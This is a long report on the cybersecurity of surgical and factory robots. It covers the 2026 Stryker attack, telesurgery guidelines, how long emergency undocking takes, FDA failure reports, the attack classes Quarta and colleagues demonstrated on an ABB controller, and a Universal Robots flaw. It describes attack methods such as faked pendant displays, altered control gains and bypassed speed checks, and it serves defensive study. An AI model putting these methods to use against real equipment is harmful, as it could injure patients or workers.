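Experts disagree about how likely such an attack is. Alemzadeh and colleagues consider it "quite probable" that an attacker could get into a robot's control system. They point to break-ins at hospitals and to a study in which firewalls protecting surgical robots could crash during a vulnerability scan, leaving the robots open to unauthorised access. In *Cybersecurity is imperative in robotic arthroplasty* (2026), the surgeons Bagaria, Vaishya and colleagues call the likelihood of an attack directly altering a joint replacement operation "extremely low", because the surgeon stays in control and the robot can move only within set boundaries.

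Neither side gives a rate. Their claims are partly compatible, since an intruder might get into a robot without being able to change the surgery. But the boundaries are reassuring only if the intruder can't get past them. On the Raven II, the malicious software got around the limits by acting after the robot had checked them. A hospital could ask its supplier which part of the robot enforces the boundaries, and whether software on the main computer can change them.

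### Hospital and supplier systems

An attacker can also harm patients by corrupting or delaying something that the operation needs. A joint-replacement robot, for example, helps the surgeon follow a plan made for each patient. Bagaria and colleagues warn that an attacker could change this plan or disrupt the robot's calibration. The robot might then carry out the wrong plan accurately, without exceeding any of its limits. They advise surgeons to check, before loading the plan file, that nobody has altered it.

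An attacker can cut off supplies without access to the robot. On 11 March 2026 a cyberattack hit Stryker, an American company that makes implants, hospital equipment and Mako, a robot for hip, knee and shoulder operations. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the attackers misused Microsoft Intune, a tool for managing a company's computers, to wipe data from thousands of devices. Handala, a group with links to Iran, claimed responsibility. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported that day that neither the company nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed the claim.

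The attack disrupted orders, production and shipping, and Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) acknowledge that hospitals had to reschedule some operations that required personalised implants. Becker's *Stryker cyberattack delayed some orthopedic cases* cites two examples from Bloomberg. Staff in Boston had already prepared a man for hip surgery when they had to postpone it because a bone-graft kit could not be delivered. A child's skull surgery had to wait until April because the custom implant was stuck abroad. *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (Whooley, 2026) reported on 10 April that the company was working normally again.

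The company said its products, including Mako, remained safe to use. It described Mako as "not a connected device" and said staff could plan knee operations directly on the robot. Other plans can arrive on encrypted USB drives, and an error message appears if a plan doesn't match the expected one. Keeping the robot off the network removes an attacker's easiest route, but Mako still takes in data from other computers, so its security also depends on theirs and on the check for mismatched plans. Investigators from Palo Alto Networks found no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' systems.

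Early statements about an attack can be wrong. Stryker first said it had found no sign of malicious software. On 23 March it reported that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, though the file could not spread. Bagaria and colleagues still repeated the original statement in May. A hospital that keeps using a supplier's equipment because of an early assurance should recheck that assurance as the investigation continues.

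Precautions may have caused some of the disruption. Becker's reports that some American health systems restricted their connections to Stryker. Healthcare Innovation's *Cyberattack on Stryker Highlights Geopolitical Tensions and Security Risks* cites a CNN report that the attack had apparently disrupted Lifenet, which ambulance crews use to send patient data to hospitals. Stryker said that Lifenet was working normally, but that some hospitals or software suppliers might have paused their own transmissions. If so, some emergency teams lost access to a working system because of a precaution.

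### Whether anyone has been harmed

There appears to be no public record of a patient harmed by a hacked surgical robot. Some news coverage suggests otherwise and needs careful reading. For example, UNN's *Cyberattack on Stryker causes hospital operation delays* claimed that the attack had "blocked" medical robots, which contradicts Stryker's account.

The lack of reports is fairly good evidence against a large or openly declared attack. A group that wanted publicity would probably announce its attack, as Handala did, and a series of similar injuries would probably attract attention. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against a single attack that somebody wanted to hide.

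Alemzadeh and colleagues stress that the effects of their attacks are hard to tell from accidental failures. *Healthcare Digitalisation and the Changing Nature of Work and Society* notes that failures reported to the FDA include robots shutting down in the middle of an operation and instruments moving unintentionally. An attack could look the same, and the hospital would probably report it as a malfunction unless someone examined the robot's software afterwards.

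A rough calculation shows how much depends on recognising an attack. If there are *n* operations, hospitals recognise a share *d* of all attacks, and nobody reports one, then with 95% confidence the rate of attacks is below about:

3 / (*n* × *d*)

If nobody recognised an attack in any of the 2.25 million robotic operations that Shakir and colleagues count for 2023, the upper limit is about 3 attacks that year, assuming hospitals would recognise every attack. If they would recognise only one in a hundred, the limit rises to about 300. These limits don't mean that any attacks happened, and nobody knows *d*, the share of attacks that hospitals would recognise. The formula also assumes that attacks are independent, but a real attacker might strike many hospitals at once.

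The good record also comes mostly from robots in the same room as the surgeon, so it is weak evidence of how telesurgery would fare if it became common.

### Requirements for telesurgery and the remaining gaps

In *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures*, Wang, Buehler and colleagues (2025) expect manufacturers of telesurgery systems to treat the network between the surgeon's console and the robot as hostile and likely to fail at any time. The console and the robot must prove their identities to each other and encrypt their messages end to end. To make sure the surgeon connects to the right robot, the two teams may also read a code to each other, and the robot accepts the connection only if the code is correct.

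The guidelines also require manufacturers to check that security measures don't slow the robot down or make it move unexpectedly. A failed security check must not disrupt an operation already under way. These requirements are sensible, but they reflect a consensus of experts, many of whom work for companies that make surgical robots. The guidelines don't set a maximum delay or include tests of whether any existing robot meets the requirements.

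Mori, Hirano and colleagues (2026) wrote *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* for the Japan Surgical Society. They prefer the telesurgery network to be separate from the internet, and they require hospitals to isolate it from the systems that hold medical records. Hospitals and manufacturers should fix known flaws in the robot's software as soon as possible, according to the severity of each flaw. As few people as possible should be able to change the robot's settings, and staff must check USB drives for malicious software before connecting them. The hospital must approve how a supplier gets remote access to maintain the robot.

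The Japanese guidelines also limit the extra delay from the network and data processing to 100 milliseconds. An attacker might exceed this limit just by slowing messages down, without breaking any encryption. In the Washington experiments, three participants, who were students, not surgeons, took two to three times as long when the researchers delayed each message by around 100 milliseconds.

The best protection against a blocked or delayed link is a surgeon at the patient's side who can finish the operation. Mori and colleagues require one whenever a remote surgeon operates the robot, and Japan currently prohibits telesurgery without a surgeon on site. The robot must let the two surgeons hand control to each other. If someone has compromised the robot itself, taking over at another console may not help, so the hospital must also have the staff and equipment to finish without it, by keyhole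 or open surgery.

Hospitals are less well equipped to detect an attack on the robot's commands. In the hinotori tests, surgeons operated on artificial organs while commercial devices added by Morohashi and colleagues monitored the network for attacks. The devices delayed messages by at most 2 milliseconds and detected a simulated scan for ways into the network, but they failed to detect some of the robot's own messages. The researchers suspect a limitation of the devices or the robot's special message format, and note that trade secrets make such formats difficult for general-purpose devices to read.

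Network monitoring cannot replace a detector like the one Alemzadeh and colleagues built, because a monitor that can't decode a command can't be used to determine whether it is dangerous. The detector requires both the contents of the command and information about how the arm would respond. Robot manufacturers already have this information, so they are in the best position to provide such a detector.

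Hospital staff may not be prepared either. Fuller and colleagues (2026) surveyed 84 clinicians, researchers, security specialists and administrators. Just under half were familiar with cybersecurity in robotic surgery, and only 24.6% of the clinical respondents knew of their organisation's cybersecurity policy. In 15 interviews, participants also described inadequate training and limited communication between manufacturers and hospitals.

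These percentages may not apply to hospitals in general. *Invitation to Participate in Cybersecurity Survey for Robotic Surgery* (Li, 2024), which was very probably for this survey, went to a mailing list for engineering academics with a request to pass it on. People who answer such an invitation probably know more about the subject than most, so awareness among ordinary operating-room staff could be even lower.

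Hospitals can rehearse their response to an attack on a surgical robot, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Telesurgery Tabletop Guide Book* (2023) helps them plan a discussion exercise for this. For telesurgery, Mori and colleagues also call for a written emergency manual that states when to suspend the remote operation and when to convert. They leave that decision to the surgeon and staff beside the patient.

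## What it costs to stop a robotic operation in progress

Whoever writes a hospital's emergency manual needs to know how stopping a robot mid-operation could harm the patient. Whether the robot stops because of an attack, a fault or the surgeon's own decision, its instruments are inside the patient, its arms are in the way, and the surgeon is at a console without sterile gloves. In simulations, teams have reached the patient within a few minutes. The harm from this delay depends mostly on what the surgeon was doing when the robot stopped.

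### From the console to the patient

When a robot stops during an operation, its arms stop moving with the instruments still inside the patient. Somebody has to announce the emergency and turn on the lights, because teams often darken the room for robotic surgery. The team then finds out whether it can restart the robot. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, some errors on the da Vinci clear after a manual reset, but others prevent the team from using the robot again in that operation.

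If the robot does not start working again, the assistant and the scrub nurse remove the instruments, detach the arms from the ports (the tubes the instruments pass through to enter the body) and push the arms aside. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams in Dresden divide this work. On the da Vinci, the assistant removes the camera arm and one instrument arm while the nurse removes the other two. On Hugo, the nurse removes three arms and the assistant removes one, so the assistant is free sooner to help the patient. If the patient is bleeding, someone must also keep pressure on the vessel while the instruments come out.

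Meanwhile the surgeon leaves the console, scrubs, puts on a gown and gloves, and takes over at the table. The team may have to let gas out of the abdomen and level the table, which can tilt head-down by 45 degrees for pelvic operations. The surgeon then continues with hand-held keyhole instruments or makes a larger incision.

Returning to the robot afterwards also takes time, because the team has to dock it again. *The use of laser-assisted cart positioning significantly reduces the docking time* gives an average docking time of 7.6 minutes for Hugo. Docking took 13.5 minutes in the first five operations and 4.4 in the last five. The da Vinci averaged 2.4 minutes, but over only five operations.

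### Measured times

Three studies timed parts of this sequence in real operating rooms with simulated patients. In *Emergent robotic surgery conversions* (2024), surgeons deliberately cut the pulmonary artery, which carries blood to the lungs, in a manikin containing a pig's lungs and beating heart. Hübler and colleagues simulated a cardiac arrest during pelvic surgery. In *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* (2019), Ballas, Cesta and colleagues used a tube and red fluid to simulate a torn blood vessel in the pelvis.

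| Study | What the researchers timed | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergent robotic surgery conversions* | From the decision to convert until the surgeon is at the table | 132 seconds | 90–193 |
| | From the first instrument out to the last | 216 seconds | 89–266 |
| | From the order to undock until all arms are away | 71 seconds | 31–214 |
| Hübler and colleagues | Undocking the da Vinci | 21 seconds | 18–26 |
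| | Undocking Hugo | 41 seconds | 30–51 |
| | From cardiac arrest to chest compressions, both robots | 46 seconds | 20–106 |
| Ballas and colleagues | From recognising the emergency to opening the abdomen, before training | 139 seconds | not given |
| | The same, after training | 89 seconds | not given |

The three intervals in the lung study may overlap, so adding them could overstate the delay. Even the shortest can be serious if a large vessel is open. If a torn vessel lost 500 millilitres of blood a minute, in 132 seconds the patient would lose about 1.1 litres, more than a fifth of an adult's blood, unless somebody at the table slowed the bleeding.

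In a cardiac arrest, the usual aim is to start chest compressions within two minutes. Hübler and colleagues cite research in which 17.1% of patients survived when staff met this limit, compared with 14.7% when they didn't. In all 18 of their own simulations, the team met the limit, though the slowest had only 14 seconds left.

In all three studies, the robot stayed on. The emergency was in the patient, and the camera and arms were working when it began. The measured times are probably too short for a forced shutdown, because the team might lose the picture from inside the body and staff might have to free a locked instrument by hand. Real patients may also slow the work. In an earlier study by the Dresden group, the same staff needed 4.0 minutes to undock the da Vinci and 5.6 minutes to undock Hugo at the end of real operations. Urgency explains part of the difference from the manikin times,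 since the staff had no reason to hurry after real operations, but a manikin is also easier to work around than a person.

### What training changes

*Emergent robotic surgery conversions* compared six teams of six people. Two teams had no training, two practised in a simulation centre, and two had a one-hour session with videos. The four trained teams also had checklists in the operating room. Every team went through five emergencies in a row, starting with the cut artery and ending with a cardiac arrest. Cameras recorded which of 25 critical steps each team completed.

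Three of the four trained teams completed 25 steps and the other completed 24, while the two untrained teams completed 24 and 21. Neither untrained team discussed a plan for undocking. One of them also failed to keep pressure on the bleeding vessel while removing the instruments, gave and received instructions without confirming them, and got in the surgeons' way while moving the robot's arms aside. The only mistake by a trained team was failing to recognise a heart rhythm that needed an electric shock.

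On average, the untrained teams completed 90% of the steps and the trained teams 99%. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time (P = 0.08). Researchers usually require less than 5%, but the limit in this study was 10% because it had so few teams. The 8% figure is probably too low, because 2 of the 15 ways to pick two of the six teams as the "untrained" pair would produce a difference this large, which is a probability of about 13%.

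One untrained team also accounts for most of the difference, since the other missed only one step. Three surgeons took part, each leading two teams with the same kind of preparation, so the surgeon's ability may explain some of the apparent effect of training. The trained surgeons reached the table no faster than the untrained ones, with both groups taking 132 seconds on average. The study is more useful as a record of mistakes than as evidence that training prevents them.

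There is better evidence that practice saves time in a cardiac arrest. Hübler and colleagues ran their scenario three times with six teams, with three teams on each robot. After the first round they introduced a flowchart telling staff to announce the emergency, turn on the lights, call for help, undock and level the table. The third round was unannounced and came three to five months later, when some people had changed teams. The average time to chest compressions fell from 58 seconds to 47 and then to 32.

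Undocking took about 30 seconds in every round. The teams saved time by starting to undock sooner, 7 seconds after the arrest instead of 19, and by wasting less time once the arms were away. Only a third of the teams announced the emergency or turned on the lights in the first round, but by the third round 83% announced it and all of them turned on the lights. No comparison group practised without the flowchart, so some of the improvement may come from repeating the same scenario.

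Hugo took twice as long to undock as the da Vinci, but this did not delay chest compressions. In five of the nine Hugo simulations, someone began compressions once all the instruments were out, while one or two arms were still attached. Hübler and colleagues still advise teams to remove the whole robot before starting compressions, because staff can check this at a glance but could easily miss an instrument left inside the patient. Hugo's alarms went off during undocking in six of the nine simulations, which made the room noisier when staff needed to hear each other.

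Ballas and colleagues tested 21 gynaecology surgeons and trainees twice, four weeks apart. The participants opened the abdomen 50 seconds sooner on average the second time, after a demonstration and practice. They knew that speed counted, and actors played the rest of the team, so the result shows how quickly one surgeon can direct an emergency, not how well a real team would work together. Several senior surgeons said that if a trainee surgeon had been assisting, they would have told the trainee to start opening the abdomen before they arrived. A hospital could therefore save time by choosing an assistant who can do this.

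In *The preparedness of urologists to manage cardiopulmonary arrest during robot-assisted surgery*, an exploratory survey, most respondents had never had formal training for a cardiac arrest during an operation, and 80% knew of no protocol for one at their hospital.

### Device failures as a guide to forced shutdowns

Device failures are the closest real-world comparison to a forced shutdown. The FDA keeps reports of suspected problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* analysed 10,624 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. In 1,104 of the reports (10.4%), the problem interrupted or prevented the operation.

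Most of the 10,624 reports concern smaller faults, such as a piece breaking off an instrument. The 536 system errors are more relevant here because the team had to restart the robot or stop using it after its safety mechanisms detected a fault they could not clear. Losing the camera picture had similar consequences.

| Type of report | Number | Restarted | Converted | Rescheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
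| System errors | 536 | 43% | 62% | 25% |
| Video problems | 275 | 19% | 53% | 34% |
| All reports | 10,624 | 3.1% | 7.3% | 2.5% |

The percentages overlap because some teams tried a restart and then converted to another method. The database lists 23 of the system errors as injuries and one as a death, but the type of event was missing or "other" for 468 of the errors, so the number of patients harmed is uncertain. Judging by these figures, a sudden stop usually seems to lead surgeons to change method or reschedule the operation. Rescheduling can be a burden if the patient has already had an anaesthetic.

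Continuing with a failed robot can make things worse. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed, causing an error that a restart could not clear. The surgeon chose to have someone hold the camera by hand instead of converting to non-robotic surgery. The operation became very long, the gas that kept the working space open escaped, and the patient was injured. According to the study, the injury resulted from a combination of the failed part, poor preparation for such errors and possibly the surgeon's decision.

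These percentages are shares of the reports, so they don't measure a patient's risk. About 98% of the reports came from manufacturers and distributors, who are legally required to report, although such reports are often described as voluntary. The count can still be incomplete, because manufacturers can report only what they learn about, and hospital staff may not mention a fault that a restart fixed. The FDA reports imply a malfunction in 0.46% of operations, while studies by individual hospitals of their own operations found an average of 3%. The gap is proportionally wider for conversions caused by failures, at about 0.045% in the FDA data and 0.9% in the hospital studies. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* found malfunctions in 3.4% of 295 operations with Senhance, another surgical robot.

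Missing reports can also distort the shares. In a hypothetical example, 100 robots stop during surgery and 30 teams convert. If hospitals report all 30 conversions but only 19 of the 70 less serious cases, conversions make up 61% of the reports but only 30% of the stops. The real 62% for system errors may therefore overstate how often a stop forces a conversion. Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because the da Vinci's manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012 and press coverage in 2013 probably prompted more reports.

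Newer data do not settle the matter. A July 2026 review by Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still calls the 2000–2013 analysis the most comprehensive available. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* used 4,568 FDA reports from 2013 to 2023 and classed 2,084 (46%) as involving harm. But the FDA received more than 5,000 reports on surgical robots in 2013 alone, so the 4,568 must be a selection, and their purpose was to train software that sorts reports. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found that 304 of 546 reported events with hip-replacement robots were hardware failures during surgery. The surgeon stays at the table throughout when a robot helps to position a hip implant, so these failures provide little evidence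 about the cost of undocking.

### When the network fails

In telesurgery, a working robot can stop because it has lost its connection to the surgeon. Mori and colleagues require a standby surgeon, without whom the patient would have to wait for another surgeon or for the connection to return. A standby surgeon who is already scrubbed may be able to take over sooner than the surgeon in an ordinary robotic operation.

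The robot's response to a lost connection should give that surgeon time to act. In *Toward safe clinical deployment of remote robotic surgery in Japan* (2025), Hara, Morihiro and colleagues repeatedly cut the connection to a hinotori robot in tests without patients. The instruments stopped at once and did not move unexpectedly. When a line failed, the secure connection returned within 5 to 11 seconds, and in most cases the remote surgeon regained control without restarting the robot. A local surgeon could take over in the meantime from a second console beside the robot. Some of the researchers work for the robot's manufacturer or the mobile network operator, so an independent test would be valuable.

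An 11-second pause is harmless if the instruments are only holding tissue aside, but it is a long time if a vessel has just torn. Hospitals therefore plan for several levels of failure. *The Realization of a Remote Robotic Breast Surgery* describes a plan in which the system switches to a fibre line if the mobile network fails. If both fail, the team pauses, and a breast surgeon at the patient's side can convert to open surgery. Mori and colleagues also require a separate line for speech and pictures between the two hospitals, so that the surgeons can still talk to each other if they lose control of the robot.

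So far, cables in the operating room have stopped more operations than the long-distance network has. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, randomly assigned 72 patients in China to remote or local robotic surgery. Surgeons 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away completed all 32 remote operations they began, without handing over to the back-up console beside the patient. The trial's only robot failure happened in the local group, when equipment crushed a cable before the patient was anaesthetised. The replacement cable arrived two days later, and the patient had the operation the day after that.

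With no failures in 32 operations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%. The surgeons had each performed more than 500 robotic operations and used dedicated network lines, so less experienced teams on ordinary networks might do worse.

*Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes five operations between two hospitals about 5 kilometres apart. The surgeon at the bedside had to take over in only one, a prostate removal, and the cause was again a cable. It came loose at the patient's hospital near the end of the operation and cut the console off from the robot, although the network between the hospitals was still working. The bedside surgeon finished the last ten minutes or so without complications, and the patient went home the next day. In another operation the power failed briefly,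 but a back-up supply kept both the robot and the connection running.

Artifon and colleagues count the takeover as a conversion, a term they use whenever the bedside surgeon takes control, whether or not that surgeon finishes by hand. The team had rehearsed the handover, and the episode shows that the plan can work. But it is weak evidence about the consequences of stopping, because little of the operation remained. A takeover while the surgeon was controlling a large vessel would have been a much harder test.

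Accounts also differ on the rule for taking over in these hospitals. Artifon and colleagues say the remote surgeon decided by judgement, with no fixed limit on delay. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program*, which covers two chest operations at the same hospitals and probably the same patients, gives a limit of 200 milliseconds. The delay never came near that limit, so the operations did not really test either rule. Staff need to know before an operation which rule applies, because they may have only seconds to act.

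### How the danger changes with the phase

Stopping a surgical robot does the least harm at the beginning and end of an operation. Before the surgeon cuts, the team can wait or postpone. By the time the surgeon closes the skin, the robot has usually been moved away from the patient, so its failure hardly matters.

The danger is greatest near large blood vessels. In a lobectomy, the removal of part of a lung, the surgeon has to free branches of the pulmonary artery, and a tear can quickly cause catastrophic bleeding. *Emergent robotic surgery conversions* cites a national database in which 6% of robotic lobectomies were converted to open surgery. Of these conversions, 17.9% were emergencies, or about 1 in 90 of all the operations. Deaths and major complications were more common among patients whose operations were converted, but the problem that led to the conversion may explain much of this.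 Similarly, in the FDA data, reported conversions were about three times as common per operation in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery.

When a clamp is holding a vessel closed, time is a more immediate concern than bleeding. For example, to remove a kidney tumour, the surgeon usually clamps the artery to the kidney, cuts out the tumour and sews up the gap before releasing the clamp. In the trial by Wang, Xia and colleagues, the kidney was typically without blood for 16 minutes in remote operations and 20 in local ones. A five-minute stop with the clamp in place would lengthen this by a quarter to almost a third. Opening the clamp early would restore the blood supply, but the wound, not yet fully sewn up, would bleed.

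The team's four main options are to pause with the instruments in place, restart the robot, hand control of the robot to another surgeon, or convert to surgery without the robot. Handing over helps if the fault is in the link or the first console, but not if the arms have failed. Restarting is a poor choice if the team suspects an attack, because the robot may start up with the same compromised software. If the patient goes into cardiac arrest, the team has to undock the robot whatever the phase of the operation.

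No study has measured how much harm a stop causes in each phase, so the table is a planning guide based on reasoning. It assumes that a surgeon who can convert is in the room.

| Phase when the robot stops | Pause | Restart | Hand over | Convert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking around, before any cutting | Little harm | Worth trying | Possible, but not urgent | Usually avoidable; the team can postpone |
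| Freeing tissue away from large vessels | Little harm for several minutes | Reasonable once the instruments have let go of tissue | Good if a second console works | Safe, but may mean a larger wound and a longer operation |
| Freeing a large vessel | Only briefly, with somebody ready to press on the vessel | Only if nothing is bleeding and the instruments are clear of the vessel | Good if the second surgeon is ready | Prepare at once; go ahead if control does not return quickly |
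| Artery clamped, organ without blood | Every minute adds to the damage | Only with a strict time limit | Best if it takes seconds | Necessary if control does not return; the clamp stays on until the surgeon can control the bleeding |
| Large vessel bleeding | Dangerous | Dangerous, because it uses up time | Only if the second surgeon can act immediately | Usually necessary, with constant pressure on the vessel |
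| Sewing two ends of bowel together | Tolerable for some minutes | Reasonable if the stitches are secure | Good | Possible, but the surgeon has to finish the join by hand |
| Closing the skin | No effect | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, since the surgeon is already working by hand |

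## How attacks on factory robots and controllers cause harm

An attacker who changes a factory robot's settings can spoil products, damage the robot or injure a worker. The attacker has more time to do this than with a surgical robot, whose surgeon watches every movement, because a factory arm can repeat its program for weeks without anyone looking closely. Injuries are usually the hardest to cause, because the attacker has to get past the safety controller as well as the main one. In 2017, though, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and nobody recognised the first shutdown they caused as an attack.

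### Inside a robot cell

A robot cell consists of one or more arms, the equipment they work with and the guarded space around them. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) describes a cell built around the IRC5, a widely used ABB controller. A cabinet holds the main computer, which reads the stored program and plans the movement, and an axis computer, which turns the plan into motor commands. A safety board in the same cabinet stops the robot through relays when, for example, someone presses the emergency button. The board consists mostly of fixed circuits, and users can't reprogram it.

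Programmers and operators use a teach pendant, a handheld unit that looks like a rugged tablet with a joystick. The IRC5's pendant has an emergency button and an enabling switch, which the operator must hold for the arm to move in manual mode. In automatic mode the arm runs the stored program unattended. A key on the cabinet selects the mode.

The plant network links the controller to programmers' computers and production systems. Some robots also have a box for remote maintenance, which may connect over the mobile phone network. Ideally the robots have a separate network, but Quarta and colleagues found that even this is often accessible from outside. They searched two services that index devices on the internet and found 28 exposed robots. At least one had its login system switched off. The count is old, and it covers only large manufacturers and one file-sharing service.

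The researchers also sent questions to 50 robotics specialists, of whom 20 replied. Five of 18 said that people could reach their robot controllers over the internet, and 15 of 17 said that nobody had ever audited the network controlling their robots. The sample is too small to represent factories in general.

### Fenced and collaborative robots

A robot arm behind a fence can move fast and carry heavy loads. Workers enter through a gate, and opening it while the robot is in automatic mode normally triggers a protective stop. Collaborative robots share their space with workers, and the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 limits the force and pressure they may apply to each part of the body.

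The safety of a collaborative robot depends more on who can change its settings than the safety of a fenced robot does, because an intruder on the network may be able to change a limit stored in software but can't move a steel fence. A fenced robot is usually heavier and faster, so it is more dangerous to anyone inside the fence when it moves unexpectedly.

### Five classes of attack

Quarta and colleagues tested an ABB IRB 140, a six-jointed arm that can lift 6 kilograms, in a cage with an IRC5 controller. They started with what a robot must do in normal use: move accurately and avoid hurting people or damaging itself. They then worked out five classes of attack that could stop it from doing so.

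| Class of attack | What the attacker changes | Possible harm | What the researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control loop | How the motors follow the planned path | Cuts or welds in the wrong place | A measurable deviation on the real arm |
| Displayed state | What the pendant shows | A worker approaches a robot that is ready to move | A false display on the real pendant |
| Actual state | The operating mode, or stop functions that run in software | The arm moves at full speed beside a person | Nothing on a robot; they found supporting evidence in the software of another model |
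| Production program | The stored task | Hidden defects in the products | Access to the program files, but no separate test |
| Calibration | Stored corrections for the joint sensors | The arm jerks or damages itself | Altered files, which they never ran on the arm |

An intruder needed a network connection to the controller to carry out these attacks, but no valid login. The researchers got in through fixed passwords and programming errors, took over the main computer and used it to load altered software onto the pendant. ABB confirmed all the flaws the researchers reported and either fixed them or reduced the risk.

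The destructive attack has the weakest evidence because it was not tested. The researchers wanted to show that false calibration data could drive the joints past their limits, but they could not risk breaking the arm or violating safety rules. Instead, they relied on the opinion of a technician who normally operated the robot, who looked at the altered files and confirmed that the effect would be destructive.

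All the experiments also used one manufacturer's equipment. Quarta and colleagues argue that the five classes apply widely because large manufacturers build their controllers in similar ways, but they stress that other controllers may not have the same flaws.

### Defective products without an alarm

A robot follows its planned path by constantly correcting its position. At each joint, the controller compares where the joint is with where it should be and drives the motor to reduce the difference. In simplified form:

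Commanded speed = gain × (planned position − actual position)

The gain determines how strongly the controller reacts to an error. When the planned position moves at a steady speed, the joint trails behind it by:

Lag = speed ÷ gain

For example, a joint that slides along a rail at 50 millimetres per second with a gain of 50 per second lags by 1 millimetre. If an attacker halves the gain, it lags by 2 millimetres. Real controllers add corrections that reduce the lag, but the principle is the same. The tool would stay on its path and arrive slightly late if all the joints lagged in proportion, but the path bends if only one joint lags more than it should.

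Quarta and colleagues halved one of the gains for the first joint of a real robot arm and programmed the arm to move in a straight line. The tool strayed from its normal path by less than 2 millimetres, which they say can be enough to destroy a workpiece, depending on the job. They didn't make any products with the altered robot. They warn that in welding, a small change could weaken a car body and endanger the car's drivers.

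An error this small may not trigger a protective stop, because the arm is still within its limits for speed, force and working area. The main controller may also check whether the arm is straying too far from its plan, but it has to allow small errors because they are normal. The researchers also found that an intruder who controlled the main computer could easily bypass the checks on speed and position.

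The factory therefore needs a check outside the robot, such as measuring finished parts with a separate instrument. If an attacker alters a share *p* of the parts and inspectors measure *n* parts chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty part is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a plant makes 2,000 parts a day, inspectors measure 50 of them, and an attacker alters one part in a hundred. The inspectors have about a 39% chance of finding a faulty part on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. In five days the plant makes about 100 faulty parts, some of which may already have reached customers. An attacker who altered every part would do more damage per day, but inspectors would find the fault with their first measurement. These figures assume that inspectors measure the dimension the attacker changed.

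### A false display

In another experiment, Quarta and colleagues changed the text on the pendant's screen so that it showed the robot in manual mode with its motors off when it was in automatic mode with its motors on. This worked because the pendant loaded its software from the main computer without checking that the software came from ABB.

A worker who wants to clear a jammed part might see on the pendant that the motors are off and walk up to the arm. The attacker can then start a program. The emergency button on this robot still works because it has its own electrical connection to the safety board, but the worker may not be able to press it before the arm hits them.

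If opening the gate stops the robot, the false display alone doesn't expose a worker to a moving robot. The attack is more dangerous if staff have bypassed the gate switch to save time, or if the robot has no gate because it is collaborative. The researchers were particularly concerned about YuMi, ABB's two-armed collaborative robot, whose operator switches between manual and automatic mode on the pendant's screen instead of with a key. They had no YuMi to test, but its software suggested that an intruder could change the mode without the operator doing anything.

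Workers shouldn't rely on a screen to decide whether it is safe to approach a robot. Before they enter a cell, they can switch off the power and lock the switch, so that nobody can start the arm from a computer. This isn't practical for collaborative robots, which people approach all day. Quarta and colleagues suggest a switch wired directly to the controller, which the operator must use to confirm any critical change of state. They also recommend that controllers and pendants reject software without a valid digital signature from the manufacturer or, for custom programs, from the customer.

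### The 2026 flaw in Universal Robots' arms

The Universal Robots flaw described earlier gave intruders a similar way into the main controller of a collaborative robot. According to Universal Robots' 11 May warning, *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), the flaw is in the Dashboard Server, a part of the PolyScope 5 software that accepts commands from other computers. Older versions passed some of this input to the arm's operating system without checking it properly.

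Firewalls normally block direct access to the Dashboard Server from the internet, so most attackers would first have to get into the plant network. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who discovered the flaw, thinks this may not be difficult. She told SecurityWeek, in *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, that such networks are often "flat", meaning that an intruder who gets into one device can reach the others.

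The flaw scores 9.8 in CVSS version 3.1 and 9.3 in version 4.0. PolyScope 5.25.1 fixes it. Factories sometimes put off updates because updating means downtime and can introduce new faults. Those that can't update at once can turn off the Dashboard Server or restrict it to trusted computers, and put the robot behind a firewall.

When the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of attacks using it, according to Universal Robots and CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026). As of 30 October, OffSeq (2026), a security company that tracks known flaws, still had no evidence of an attack. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026) describes the flaw as "confirmed to be exploited in the wild", but the other records don't support this, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, especially if they only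 altered products.

Mens calls complete control of one robot the least severe outcome, and says an intruder could then compromise a whole fleet and the equipment connected to it. But neither Universal Robots nor CISA says the flaw lets an intruder change the separate safety system. If it doesn't, the arm's speed and force limits still apply. Those limits protect a worker only if they suit the tool, because an arm holding sharp metal can wound someone with very little force.

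### How much a safety system protects

Researchers at the security company Trend Micro and Politecnico di Milano, the university behind the 2017 study, found that a correctly configured safety system makes it hard to cause damaging movements. This finding counts against the more alarming descriptions of hacked factory robots. It is plausible because, when Quarta and colleagues took over the ABB cell's main computer and pendant, the emergency button still had its own connection to relays that no user can reprogram.

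The finding doesn't cover small defects, which can be caused without any damaging movement. It also applies only if the safety measures are correctly configured. In the 2017 survey, 11 of 18 specialists had customised their robots' safety measures, and 5 of 17 found the standard ones too limiting for their work. A customised system can be safe, but any change could set a limit too high or leave a zone unprotected. An attacker who controls the main computer could then drive the robot up to that limit or into that zone.

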